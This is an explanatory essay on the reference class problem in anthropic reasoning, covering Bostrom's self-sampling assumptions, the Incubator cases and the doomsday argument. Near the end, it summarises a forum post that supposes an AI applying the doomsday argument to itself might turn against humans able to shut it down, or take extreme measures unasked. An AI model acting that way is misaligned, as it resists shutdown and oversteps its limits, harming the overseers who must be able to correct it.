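# The reference class problem in anthropic reasoning and doomsday arguments

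## How the choice of class changes a probability

Anthropic reasoning deals with evidence about your own place in the world, such as the fact that you live in this century, on this kind of planet, or at all. In many anthropic arguments, you treat yourself as a random member of some group of observers, called the reference class, and draw a conclusion from your position in it. The reference class problem is the question of who belongs to that group. The best-known of these arguments is the doomsday argument, according to which being among the first hundred billion or so humans is evidence that few more will follow.

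Statistics has an older problem of the same name. In an 1876 example from the logician John Venn, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis wants to know his chance of living to sixty-one. Death rates differ among Englishmen, fifty-year-old men and people with tuberculosis, so the answer depends on which class he uses. The anthropic version is odder, because the person choosing the class is also the item sampled from it, and because some possible members may never exist.

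### The self-sampling assumption

In *Anthropic Bias*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gave the shared step its usual form, the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class who actually exist. This wording, which he called preliminary, does not specify who is in the class or whether each member should have the same chance of being "you". The cases below assume equal chances.

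The simplest of them, Dungeon, comes from the book's chapter *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*. The world consists of a dungeon with a hundred cells and one prisoner in each. Ninety of the cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. You are one of the prisoners, all of whom know this. You should be ninety per cent confident that your cell is blue, because ninety per cent of observers are in blue cells and you know nothing that sets you apart from the rest.

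Most people accept at once that each prisoner should be 90% confident that his cell is blue, but Bostrom also argues for it. If every prisoner bets on blue, ninety of them win. This is only suggestive, because all hundred would win if they bet according to a list of everyone's correct colour, though no prisoner could tell which list was right. The better argument uses betting odds. The prisoners all have the same evidence, so they should all have the same credence (degree of belief) in blue, and 90% is the only credence that protects them from bets on which they are certain to lose money as a group. If their credence were 80%, each would think it fair to sell for 80 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if his cell is blue. Together they would take in $80 and pay out $90.

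The prisoners need not have been assigned to their cells by lottery. The answer would still be 90% if they had been in the same cells since the beginning of the universe, provided they know nothing that bears on the colour. The members of a class also don't have to live at the same time. Bostrom borrows a case from the philosopher John Leslie in which three people receive an emerald in one century and five thousand others receive one several centuries later. If you have an emerald and do not know which century it is, you should bet on the later one, because if everybody did so, five thousand people would win and three would lose. In a variant, the small batch of people is of one sex and the large batch is of the other, and a woman who knows only the plan should conclude that the large batch is very probably female. Anyone who accepts these conclusions is already using a fairly broad reference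 class, which includes both sexes and people who live centuries apart.

### Incubator

In Bostrom's Incubator thought experiment, unlike in the previous cases, you don't know how many observers there are. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the machine makes two rooms, with a black-bearded man in one and a white-bearded man in the other. If it lands tails, the machine makes one room, with a black-bearded man in it. The rooms are dark at first, and everyone in them knows the set-up. Then the lights come on, and you see that your beard is black. What probability should you now give to heads?

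Under SSA the calculation has three steps.

1. Before the lights come on, the coin is fair and you have no other information, so Heads and Tails each get 1/2.
2. If the coin fell tails, the only observer has a black beard, so the probability of seeing black is 1. If it fell heads, one observer out of two has a black beard, so the probability is 1/2.
3. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two:

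P(Tails | black) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3.

Bostrom argues that seeing a black beard should lower your credence in Heads below 1/2, even though the coin was fair. A white beard would have proved that the coin fell heads, and if one possible finding would raise your credence in Heads, the other must lower it for your credences to be consistent. The SSA figures meet this requirement. In the dark, you have a 1/4 chance of finding a white beard, which would raise your credence in Heads to 1, and a 3/4 chance of finding a black one, which would lower it to 1/3. The weighted average is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, which is your credence before you look.

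The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) gives another consistent way to end at 1/2, starting from a different credence. Under SIA, you treat your existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Other things being equal, a hypothesis with twice as many observers gets twice the credence before you learn anything else about yourself. In Incubator, SIA raises your credence in Heads to 2/3 while the lights are off, and seeing that you have a black beard returns it to 1/2.

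| Rule | Tails, in the dark | Tails, after seeing a black beard |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the coin throughout | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| SSA alone | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Bostrom rejects SIA. The physicist Olum (2000) defends it in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* and credits the idea to Dennis Dieks. SIA is appealing partly because it makes the answer independent of the choice of class, whereas with SSA alone the answer still depends on that choice. The 2/3 is also only Bostrom's working assumption, which he revises in a later chapter, *Observation Selection Theory*, by sampling from observer-moments, brief stretches of one observer's experience.

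### A rock in the other room

In a variant of this case, on heads the machine puts a rock in the other room instead of the white-bearded man. You find that you are the man with the black beard. You were certain to find this on either outcome, because you could not have found yourself being a rock. Both probabilities in step 2 are therefore 1, and your credence in Tails is 1/2.

In both versions, you know that you are not the thing in the other room, which you may never meet and which has no influence on the coin. Yet what you should believe about the coin differs between the versions, only because your reference class includes men but not rocks. Bostrom excludes the rock because the arguments for SSA do not apply to it, since a rock cannot bet or be mistaken and nobody can be unsure whether he is one.

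The general rule behind both versions is short. Suppose that two hypotheses, A and B, each allow for exactly one class member in your position. Under SSA, the probability of being that member is 1 divided by the size of the class, so the larger class gives the lower probability. Hence:

posterior odds of A against B = prior odds of A against B × (class size under B / class size under A).

The posterior odds are the odds after you take your position into account. In the original Incubator, the posterior odds of Tails against Heads are 1:1 × 2/1, or two to one. With the rock, they are 1:1 × 1/1, so they stay at one to one.

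Not every use of SSA depends on who or what is included in the reference class. Suppose that polar bears replace the prisoners in ten of the blue cells in Dungeon. If the bears are outside the class, it has 90 members, 80 of them in blue cells, so your credence in blue is 80/90. If the bears are inside the class, it has 100 members, but you know that you are one of the 90 that are not bears, and 80 of those are in blue cells, so your credence is again 80/90. The answers match because only one population is in question, and knowing that you are not a bear removes the bears from the calculation.

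Olum shows the same contrast with two cases involving chimpanzees. In the first, God makes two sets of rooms. One has ten rooms with a human in each, and the other has a thousand, with humans in rooms 1 to 10 and chimpanzees in the rest. You are a human in one of the first ten rooms of your set. You are equally likely to be in either set, however intelligent chimpanzees are. In the second case, God tosses a coin and makes only one of the two sets. If chimpanzees are in the reference class, the odds favour the small set by 1,000 to 10, so the probability that you are in it is about 99%. If they are not, the probability is 50%. Olum thinks it absurd that you should need to know how clever chimpanzees are when you already know that you are not one, and counts this against using SSA without SIA, which requires deciding whether chimpanzees belong in the class.

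The probability depends on the choice of class when the hypotheses imply different numbers of members under at least one of the disputed definitions. In *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom notes that the paradoxical results of SSA seem to come from the same difference in numbers.

### The doomsday calculation

The future of the human race is a case of that sort. The cosmologist Brandon Carter was the first to think of the doomsday argument, in the early 1980s, but he did not publish it. Leslie published it in 1989 and became its most prolific defender. The astrophysicist Richard Gott found the argument independently and published a version in 1993 that, unlike Leslie's, does not use prior probabilities.

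Bostrom's chapter *The Doomsday Argument* has a worked example. Suppose the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. From what you know of wars, asteroids and other risks, you give the smaller total a probability of 5% and the larger one 95%. Then you take account of your birth rank, your place in the order in which members of the class are born, which Bostrom puts near 60 billion. The probability of having that rank is one in 200 billion if the smaller total is right and one in 200 trillion, a thousand times less, if the larger one is. The prior odds of 5:95, or 1:19, therefore become 1,000:19, and the probability of the smaller total rises from 5% to about 98%.

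The exact rank hardly affects the result. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* gives a newer estimate of about 117 billion births so far. That is still below both totals, so the ratio remains a thousand and the answer 98%. The prior matters more, since somebody who began with one chance in a thousand for the smaller total would end near 50%. Unless the prior is certain, though, the probability always shifts towards the hypothesis with fewer people.

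In practice the shift can be much smaller than in the example. In *The end is nigh*, Leslie (1996) initially put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%, and the argument raised his estimate to 40%, which multiplies the odds by about thirteen. He also thought the argument was much weaker if the world is indeterministic, which may explain some of the difference.

The arithmetic is beyond dispute, as an example with urns shows. Suppose one urn holds ten numbered balls and another holds a million, and you choose between them by tossing a fair coin. If you draw ball number 7, the odds are now 100,000 to 1 in favor of the ten-ball urn. A critic can still dispute whether being born is like drawing a ball. Bostrom, who thinks the argument ultimately fails, points out a difference between the two. You can imagine having drawn a ball without looking at its number, or sitting in the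 dark before you see your beard, and in that state the SSA probabilities seem right. It is much harder to describe a state in which you have all your actual evidence about the risks to humanity but no idea of your birth rank. Without such a state, a person who does not already find the SSA probabilities compelling has no clear reason to adopt them.

Even if you adopt them, the thousandfold shift also requires that the larger total consist of members of your class. If the additional 199.8 trillion were outside the class, like the rock, both hypotheses would give a class of 200 billion, the ratio would be 1, and the probability of the smaller total would stay at 5%. Carter's own principle does not fully specify who belongs to the class. Carter (2004), in *Anthropic principle in cosmology*, spreads prior probability evenly over all "observers sufficiently comparable with ourselves". He means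 this to include extraterrestrials of similar intellect, but he does not say how similar they must be. He thinks such details do not matter for the rough uses in the literature so far.

### Doubtful members

Bostrom includes men with beards in the reference class and excludes rocks, armchairs, planets, plants and bacteria. He then lists four kinds of case that his arguments do not settle. The first is creatures whose intellect may be too limited, such as chimpanzees, Neanderthals, people with severe brain damage, and people who cannot follow the probabilistic reasoning that SSA requires. The second is those who lack information, such as a person in one of the rooms who has never heard about the coin. The third is those who have the ability and the information but do not happen to think of applying SSA. The fourth is exotic minds, including angels, superintelligent computers and posthumans.

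The tests that excluded the rock give no clear answer for these cases. It is unclear whether a severely brain-damaged person can bet, or whether you could have found yourself as such a person, since whoever remained after that much damage might no longer be you. Bostrom does not claim that one can leave the class in all four directions, and he suspects that no mind is too intelligent to belong. He adds that the vagueness often matters little, because the inventor of a thought experiment can leave out doubtful creatures, and many real applications give much the same result wherever one draws the line. The vagueness is more troublesome for the doomsday argument, because nearly all the members of its larger total are still to come, and a great many of them could be posthumans if the human race lasts that long.

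## The doomsday argument: Leslie's free choice of class, and whether machines count

John Leslie thought that borderline members of the reference class caused little trouble, because you can include them or leave them out depending on what you want to know. Leslie (1996), in *The end of the world*, compares people to coloured, numbered balls in an urn. If you draw a red ball, you can treat it as a sample of the red balls or of the red-or-pink balls, and Bayes' theorem applies either way. It doesn't matter that red shades gradually into pink, as long as you decide which balls you are asking about. Similarly, you can count people with three arms or godlike intelligence as human if you want to know how long our much-modified descendants will last, or leave them out if you care only about two-armed people. Franceschi (2009), in *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument*, notes that Leslie's one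 reservation was that the class should not be extremely wide or extremely narrow.

Complete freedom to choose the class seems to allow absurd predictions, though. For example, the class could be everyone born this week or later. If births continue for another century, somebody born this week is among the very first members, so the argument appears to show that the human race is about to end. Leslie, crediting Carter, replies that you must adjust the prior to suit the class. A person born knowing all of human history would have thought it extremely unlikely that the race would end that week, and Leslie thinks this is enough to block the conclusion.

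We can test the reply with Leslie's own figures. Spread evenly over the 26,000 weeks of five centuries, his initial 5% risk of extinction is about one chance in 520,000 per week. With steady births, the class is 26,000 times larger if the race lasts all five centuries than if it ends this week. The odds of extinction this week, against survival for all five centuries, therefore rise from 1:494,000 to 1:19. Leslie is right that you should still not expect the race to end this week, but odds of 1:19 are not reassuring, and babies born next week could reach the same result about that week.

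Bostrom gives a worse example in *The Doomsday Argument*, a class consisting of everyone born either on the day you were born or after the year 2002. Once births after 2002 far outnumber births on that day, you are improbably early in the class. Anyone who used this class at the time would have had to expect extinction in the first few months of 2003.

### One prior, two answers

Bostrom's main objection uses a less contrived class, the people who know that Francis Crick and James Watson discovered the structure of DNA. Suppose you are convinced that there will be such people for exactly as long as there are humans. The same prior probability then applies to both groups ending. Bostrom sets the probability of extinction before 2100 at 25%. He gives no population totals, so the ones in this table are invented.

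| Reference class | Total if extinction comes by 2100 | Total if it comes later | Probability of extinction by 2100, after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All humans | 130 billion | 1,300 billion | 77% |
| People who know about Crick and Watson | 3 billion | 900 billion | 99% |

The prior odds are 1:3 in both rows. If the class is all humans, the later date makes it ten times larger, so the odds become 10:3. If the class is only those who know about Crick and Watson, the later date makes it three hundred times larger, so the odds become 100:1. The same person, with the same evidence about the same event, therefore gets two incompatible answers. A different prior would change both answers but would not make them agree, unless the person was already certain.

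You can adjust the prior consistently, but doing so does not give Leslie the freedom he wanted. You start with all humans as the class and take into account only that you know about Crick and Watson. If extinction comes by 2100, about 2.3% of all humans ever know this, and if it comes later, about 69% do. Your knowledge is therefore thirty times more probable if extinction comes later, which cuts the 25% prior for extinction by 2100 to about 1.1%. If you then switch to the narrow class, the factor of three hundred brings the probability back to 77%. The two classes agree, but only because you used the wider one to adjust the prior. And 1.1% is no longer the prior you formed by thinking about wars and asteroids, which is what Bostrom means when he complains that such numbers are arbitrary.

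The comparison with the urn fails here. If you redefine "red", you change your question, but the balls you could have drawn are still the ones in the urn. No actual draw takes place with people, so when you redefine the class, you also change the pool you imagine yourself coming from.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, defend a view close to Leslie's, using the same arithmetic as the adjustment above. Your share of a wide class equals your share of a narrower class within it, multiplied by the narrower class's share of the wide one. They run two overlapping doomsday calculations, one for *Homo sapiens* and one for the whole genus *Homo*, and each favours a smaller total for its own group. They conclude that the choice of class makes no difference to substantive conclusions if the class is large enough for the question, but that a class too small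 for the question gives incorrect results.

That already limits free choice. The agreement between the classes is also conditional. The two calculations of how many *Homo sapiens* there will be give the same answer when your beliefs about the species' share of the genus do not depend on its total number. In the DNA case, the share does depend on the hypothesis, as it is 2.3% under one and 69% under the other.

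A different defence would exclude the DNA class because of how it was chosen. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, considers multiple classes harmless, and illustrates this by ranking people from south to north by place of birth. He was born at about 56°N, and he can estimate how many people were born north of him from the number born south of him, whether he counts Scots, Europeans or everyone. But if he started counting at a landmark just to the south, he would find few people in between and wrongly infer that few live to the north. Counting humanity from the invention of nuclear weapons is the same mistake, because we can always pick a recent landmark with hindsight. The discovery of the structure of DNA is another such landmark. Simpson's advice removes many classes that begin too recently, but it doesn't help us decide where a class should end. He mentions strong AI as a landmark that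 may lie just ahead of us, which we can't yet use in this way.

Some narrow reference classes appear to work. A person with haemophilia might use the number of haemophiliacs born so far to estimate how many there will ever be, and this seems no stranger than the doomsday argument. Bostrom argues that it seems to work because we tacitly assume haemophiliacs will remain a roughly constant fraction of humanity. If one person in ten thousand has the disease, a total of 200 billion humans would include 20 million haemophiliacs, and a total of 200 trillion would include 20 billion. The larger total is a thousand times the smaller for both groups, so both classes give the same shift in probability.

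Now suppose that a genetic treatment may remove haemophilia from the population long before humans die out. Using invented figures again, say there will be 200 trillion humans either way, with 20 million haemophiliacs if the treatment succeeds and 20 billion if it fails. A haemophiliac who started at even odds would now be 99.9% sure of success, while a healthy person who had read the same clinical trials would stay at 50%. Bostrom doubts that having the disease gives anyone such a reason to be optimistic about its cure.

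### Counting machine minds

Leslie also suggested that the choice of class might not matter much. The argument could be useful as a warning about the next few centuries alone, and he thought people were unlikely in that time to transfer human thought processes to machines and call the machines human. Bostrom replied in 2002 that many people who had thought seriously about the subject expected machines with human-level thought before 2050. He added that the difficulty of choosing a class might be a sign of a flaw in the argument itself, which would matter regardless of when such machines were built.

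Leslie's timetable looks much less plausible today. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Such a forecast would make little sense if very capable machines were centuries away.

Three hypotheses with invented priors illustrate what depends on whether machines belong to the reference class. Under the first, humans die out after 200 billion births and nothing succeeds them. Under the second, 200 billion humans are followed by 200 trillion machine minds. Under the third, there are 200 trillion humans and no machine minds.

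| Hypothesis | Prior | If machines are members | If they are not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion humans, no successors | 10% | 99.1% | 18% |
| 200 billion humans, then 200 trillion machines | 45% | 0.45% | 82% |
| 200 trillion humans | 45% | 0.45% | 0.1% |

If machines are members of the reference class, the second and third hypotheses both imply a class about a thousand times larger than the first does, and the doomsday argument lowers the odds of each relative to the first by that factor. If only humans are members, the first two hypotheses imply classes of the same size, and the argument counts against only the third.

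Whether or not the class includes machines, the probability that there will be 200 billion humans rather than 200 trillion is more than 99%. Someone who asks only about the number of humans can therefore ignore the machines in this example, much as Leslie hoped. But the probability that machine minds will succeed us is 0.45% if the class includes them and 82% if it does not. The rule that Brewer and colleagues propose would seem to favour including machines, because a class without them is too small for a question about them. But the rule does not explain why you should think you might have been a machine, which someone who leaves machines out of the class would deny.

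Neither column is a forecast about AI risk. The odds that machines will replace us, rather than that we will die out without successors, were 4.5 to 1 both before and after the calculation, so the 82% is no evidence for the first hypothesis over the second. Both rose because the third hypothesis fell, and the preference for machines comes entirely from the invented prior.

The first hypothesis covers every extinction without successors, whether the cause is a pandemic, an asteroid or an AI system that leaves no minds behind, so the 99.1% does not mean that AI will probably kill everyone. The updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a forecast from users of the forecasting site Metaculus, whose mean probability of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% as of March 2026, with AI contributing about three of the five percentage points. The doomsday argument does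 not distinguish between causes that leave equal numbers of observers, so if all those catastrophes left the same total, it would raise their probabilities together and AI's share would remain about three-fifths. If the AI catastrophes were instead followed by trillions of machine minds that belonged to the class, the argument would make the AI catastrophes less likely and the others more likely.

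Neither column shows whether it would be good or bad for machines to succeed us. The second hypothesis covers machines that exterminated us, machines that outlived a human race that died of something else, and machines into which people had gladly moved their minds. The numbers in the class are the same in all three cases, so the argument gives the same result for each.

### Readings without a catastrophe

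Bostrom points out that even a sound doomsday argument need not mean that a catastrophe is near. The prior probability of early extinction may be so low that we are still likely to survive for a long time after the argument raises it. There may be infinitely many humans, in which case it is unclear what the argument implies. He also gives two readings on which the number of births is limited, as the argument predicts, but no early disaster occurs.

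Humanity could last much longer if its population shrank, because the argument limits the number of future births, not years. On Gott's version, there is a 75% chance that fewer than 180 billion more people will be born. With 12 billion people living about 80 years each, those births would take 1,200 years. With 12 million people, they would take 1.2 million years. Leslie's alarm therefore depends partly on the assumption that birth rates will stay near or above their present level for most of human history. A critical review of his book in the London Review of Books called this assumption dubious.

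On the other reading, humans turn into posthumans who belong to a different reference class. The argument would then show only that this change will probably come before the total number of humans ever born is vastly larger than it is now. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, counts this flexibility about the class against the argument. Our descendants might colonise the galaxy only after they have begun implanting computers in their brains. If the implants disqualified them from the class, the argument might give us no reason to think colonisation less likely.

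Franceschi welcomes the same possibility. In his version, our subspecies dies out but a more advanced human subspecies follows, so the narrow class ends while the wider one survives. He calls this outcome reassuring and assigns only a quarter of the probability to a frightening doomsday. He gets this figure by dividing the probability equally among four scenarios that he sees no objective reason to rank, not from evidence about any danger. Whether being succeeded is reassuring depends on how the successors came to replace us and what they are like.

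### Recent arguments about AI

Several writers have applied the reasoning to AI, usually with a class that includes conscious machines. Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, takes the class to be all conscious observers in space and time. He samples from observer-moments and gives larger minds more weight, because otherwise the many non-human animals would make humans atypical. He then argues that one superintelligent AI would probably lead to many, which would make up most of the conscious experience in the world. Our minds would then be improbably small, so such AIs probably do not dominate, and this makes it less likely that we will create any.

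This resembles the column of the table in which machines are members, but here a single large mind can also count for many small ones. Pereira does not claim to have found a particular obstacle to superintelligence. It might be harder to build than people imagine, or we might destroy ourselves first. His conclusion concerns the universe as a whole, so superintelligence could still arise on Earth if it is rare elsewhere. The argument fails if superintelligent machines are not conscious, although he thinks they could be.

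A forum post, *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious*, tentatively argues for that escape. It also counts conscious AIs as observers, but infers that the minds that fill the future may not be conscious. The two arguments rest on the same shift, which counts against advanced AI both arriving and being conscious, so a person who is sure of one will reject the other.

A commenter on the post imagines two universes, each with 10¹¹ humans who go on to create AI. In the first, the AI multiplies into 10⁵⁰ conscious minds, and in the second it is not conscious. A human who reasons in the doomsday way gives odds of about 10³⁹ to 1 that he is in the second universe, but half of all the humans are in the first. The reply is that "half" counts only humans, and that if you cannot distinguish humans from AIs, only about one observer in 10³⁹ is wrong. The two disagree about whether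 the error rate among humans or among all observers matters, which is the reference class problem.

Much narrower classes give odder results. *The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument* (2025), a joke with a point, counts mentions of the doomsday argument on the web forum LessWrong. There had been 44 in sixteen years, so the median forecast is 44 more, ending in 2041. The paper concludes that AI is a long way off and we can relax. The researcher Alexey Turchin had earlier used the class of people who know about the doomsday argument, which he dated from 1993, and calculated a 50% chance that this class would disappear by 2043. Both calculations predict an early end because both classes began recently.

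Finally, an AI might apply the argument to itself. *Will an AGI ASI adopt the doomsday argument*, another forum post, considers what would follow if the number of AIs kept growing exponentially. An AI that counted only AIs would see about a 50% chance, at each doubling of their number, that AIs were about to come to an end, and it might turn against humans who could shut it down. An AI that counted humans and AIs together would expect both to end soon, and even a well-meaning one might take extreme measures to protect people from a danger for which it had no other evidence. The post estimates, for illustration, that an AI that counted only AIs would add about 0.1% to the probability of a catastrophe, but the inputs are guesses and the result could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

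## Bostrom's limits on how wide or narrow the class may be

If people can't choose the reference class freely, a simple solution is for everyone to use the same one. The obvious candidate is the widest, the universal class, which contains every observer who will ever exist or, in a later refinement, every observer-moment. Bostrom allows this class but denies that reason requires it, because he objects to what it would oblige some people to believe.

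### The serpent's advice

In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom imagines Adam and Eve as the only humans so far. They know that if Eve has a child, God will expel them from Eden and they will have billions of descendants. A serpent tells them not to worry. If Eve has a child, they will have been the first two of more than two billion people, and the probability of being that early is less than one in a billion. If she does not, they will be the only people ever to live, and the probability of being among the first two is 1. Based on ordinary experience, the prior probability of pregnancy is about one half, so the posterior odds against it are more than a billion to one.

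Under SSA with the universal class, the serpent's arithmetic is correct, and medical knowledge does not change Eve's conclusion. Even if she can consult statistics from a huge population of lobotomized humans, who Bostrom stipulates are outside the class, she must still regard the risk as practically nil.

In a second version, Adam is tired of hunting. He and Eve firmly intend to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. The chance of such a deer is normally one in ten thousand, but if no deer comes, they will have billions of descendants, so Adam should be about 99.999% sure that the deer will come.

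Bostrom argues that this does not give Adam magical powers. Adam's intention would be a sign that a deer was coming but not the cause, as a falling barometer is a sign of rain. Someone outside the reference class would still put the chance at one in ten thousand, and if Adam had tried the scheme, he would almost certainly have seen no deer. Misleading two people in a very unusual position does not discredit SSA either, since the ten prisoners in red cells in Dungeon also lose their bets. But Bostrom still finds it deeply counterintuitive that, under SSA, Adam and Eve would be rational to expect these things.

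Bostrom describes Leslie as quite willing to accept such consequences. But Leslie made an exception for Eve. In correspondence with Bostrom, he denied that she should dismiss the risk, because he thought the reasoning worked smoothly only if the relevant part of the future was already as good as determined. Bostrom considers determinism irrelevant, and says we can judge SSA by what it would imply if we knew that the world was deterministic. He has no further argument against someone who accepts all the results, but he offers everyone else a way to avoid them.

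### Observer-moments

The solution starts from the fact that you can be unsure what time it is as well as who you are, which SSA ignores. Under the Strong Self-Sampling Assumption (SSSA), you therefore reason as if your present observer-moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class. Suppose that the only observer who ever exists is a man with severe amnesia, who spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2. At any point, he should be two-thirds confident that he is in Room 1. The moments can last five seconds or an hour, as long as they are all equally long.

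In *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom applies SSSA to a new version of Incubator, in which everyone spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on. If each hour counts as one observer-moment, heads produces four moments and tails produces two. Either way, a man knows that his beard is black at exactly one of them. What he should believe about the coin at that moment depends on his reference class.

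| His reference class | Probability of being at that moment if tails | Probability of being at that moment if heads | His credence in Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| All observer-moments | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Only moments of knowing that one's beard is black | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The first row matches the result of ordinary SSA. The second row avoids the shift towards the hypothesis with fewer observers. It does so without SIA, since a man in the dark still gives Heads a probability of 1/2, whereas under SIA he would give it 2/3.

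The same change resolves Eve's case. Her observer-moments from before she knows whether she will have a child can form a class with Adam's from that stage, separate from those of later people, who know the outcome. Her moments are then typical of their class whether or not she becomes pregnant, so the risk of pregnancy returns to one half.

### Losing information

The answer in the second row seems to break a rule that Bostrom himself used for the original Incubator, where he argued that if seeing a white beard would raise your credence in Heads, seeing a black one must lower it. Here, a man in the dark has a 1/4 chance of seeing a white beard, which would raise his credence to 1, and a 3/4 chance of seeing a black one, which would leave it at 1/2. His expected credence after seeing the beard is therefore 5/8, although his credence in the dark is 1/2.

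A bookmaker could exploit the gap. In the dark, the man thinks 33 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, with the sale cancelled if his beard turns out to be white. Once he sees that it is black, he thinks 50 cents is a fair price for the same ticket. A bookmaker who buys it from him at the first price and sells it back at the second makes 17 cents, whichever way the coin fell.

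Bostrom answers that you have to update your earlier beliefs in the ordinary way only if you have gained information without losing any that matters. In the dark, the man knew that he was currently ignorant about his beard. This is no longer true when the lights come on. The thought "at this moment I have a black beard" is also now about a different moment. So his indexical information (about who, where and when he is) has changed, not just grown. His earlier figure of 1/3 came from a reference class that need not include his present moment. In *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, Bostrom (2007) similarly defends a model of his that also appears to violate Bayesian updating.

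But this sort of information changes whenever time passes, including in all the ordinary cases where nobody doubts that we should update. Bostrom therefore claims only that the change could be relevant. This allows the man to use a separate class, but he would also make no mistake by putting every moment in one class and answering 1/3.

*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* rejects changing the reference class because doing so only ignores evidence. If a small population guarantees that you are early and a large one does not, then being early is evidence for the small one. In the paper's example, Adam does not know that he is the first human, or even what year it is. He wonders whether the first human has no descendants or enough to bring the total to ten billion people. If he rejects SIA and then learns that he is the first human, this should favour the hypothesis that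 the first human has no descendants by about ten billion to one.

Bostrom's reply to the bookmaker would apply here too, because once Adam knows who he is, he can belong to a different reference class than before. Learning who he is would then not change what he believes about his descendants. That is hard to accept if a minute earlier he thought he might be any one of ten billion people. The objection is weaker if Adam has always known that he was first, as in Bostrom's story.

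### The Observation Equation

Bostrom's general rule, the Observation Equation, works with any choice of class. You take each possible world and divide its prior probability equally among the observer-moments in it that belong to your class. Then you add up the shares of the moments that have your evidence and for which the hypothesis is true, and divide by the total share of all moments that have your evidence. In the notation of Bostrom (2005):

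P_α(h | e) = (1/γ) × Σ P_α(w_σ) / |Ω_α ∩ Ω(w_σ)|, summed over every σ in Ω_h ∩ Ω_e.

Here α is your present observer-moment, P_α is your probability function, h is the hypothesis and e is your evidence. Ω_h and Ω_e are the sets of possible observer-moments for which h and e, respectively, are true. σ is any moment in both sets, and w_σ is the world that contains it. Ω_α is your reference class, and Ω(w_σ) is the set of all observer-moments in that world. The denominator is therefore the number of members of your reference class in that world. The constant γ makes the probabilities of the competing hypotheses add up to 1.

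With a single class in Incubator, the one relevant moment under heads gets 1/2 divided by 4, or 1/8, and the one under tails gets 1/2 divided by 2, or 1/4. The sum is 3/8, which is γ, so the probability of Heads is 1/8 divided by 3/8, or 1/3. The denominator leaves out observer-moments outside the class, just as it leaves out the rock in the other room.

The equation fails if a world contains infinitely many members of your reference class, because the denominator is then infinite. Bostrom suggests counting only the members within a certain distance and letting that distance grow, but in some worlds the proportions never converge. If the only observer in a world sees A for one day, B for two days, A for four days, B for eight days, and so on forever, it is not obvious how probable it is that he is seeing A now.

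### Why the narrowest class fails

For those who find the universal class too wide, the natural alternative is the minimal class, which contains only the observer-moments that you cannot tell apart from your own. A person with a pain in his toe and a person with a pain in his finger are in different minimal classes, because each can tell which of the two he is. The definition is exact and leaves no room for personal judgment. It also gives a probability of 1/2 in Incubator and blocks the serpent's argument.

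Bostrom rejects the minimal reference class because it would make much of cosmology impossible. In a large enough universe, random processes such as radiation from black holes would somewhere produce a brain in every possible state. The observations of these brains, called freak observers, are not reliable evidence about their world. Suppose one theory puts the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe, at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and another puts it at 3.1. We measure 2.7. On the first theory, nearly everyone who measures the temperature gets that result. On the second, only freak observers and people with rare illusions do, though a large enough universe is certain to contain some. Our measurement should clearly favour the first theory. But if we use the minimal class, everyone in it observes 2.7 on either theory, so our observation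 has probability 1 on both and favours neither.

The Observation Equation shows that this problem is general. Suppose a world contains n moments with exactly your evidence. Under the minimal class, these are the only members, so each gets 1/n of the world's prior probability and together they get all of it, whatever n is. Every world in which at least one observer has your evidence therefore keeps its prior. In a universe large enough to contain every observation, no observation could favour one theory over another.

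Bostrom gives a smaller example, Blackbeards and Whitebeards. Two theories are equally probable at first, and each implies three rooms with one man in each. On the first theory, two of the men have black beards and one has a white beard. On the second, one has a black beard and two have white ones. Each man can see only his own beard, and yours is black. The minimal class includes only black-bearded men, so both theories keep their prior of 1/2. If the class includes all three men, your probability of having a black beard is 2/3 on the first theory and 1/3 on the second, so the probability of the first theory rises to 2/3. Bostrom thinks 2/3 is clearly the right answer.

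His treatment of the two bearded cases needs some justification. He gets 1/2 in Incubator by separating the men who know that their beards are black from those who know that theirs are white, but he rejects the 1/2 that the same separation gives in Blackbeards and Whitebeards. He points out that the white-bearded man in Incubator can deduce that the coin fell heads, while everyone in the other case is still unsure which theory is true. He tentatively suggests that observer-moments might belong together if they apply the same rule to the problem, and that we should choose the rule that we expect to be right for the largest fraction of those who apply it. But he notes that it is hard to say when two people follow the same rule, and that we need credences to work out how often a rule would be right, although the rule is supposed to supply those credences.

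A small change to Incubator creates another difficulty. Suppose that when the coin falls tails, the machine mistakenly gives the only man a white beard one time in a thousand. A man with a white beard is then almost, but not completely, sure of heads. If this slight uncertainty is enough to put him in the same reference class as the man with the black beard, a fault that hardly ever occurs lowers the black-bearded man's credence in heads from 1/2 to about 1/3.

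### Arguments that survive a change of class

Many classes remain between the two extremes. In his last chapter, *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, Bostrom considers an anthropic argument scientifically rigorous if it gives much the same result for every class that a reasonable person could use. He compares the class to a prior probability. Somebody with a strange enough prior could look at all the evidence and still doubt that the moon is smaller than the Earth, but the moon's size is not therefore a matter of opinion.

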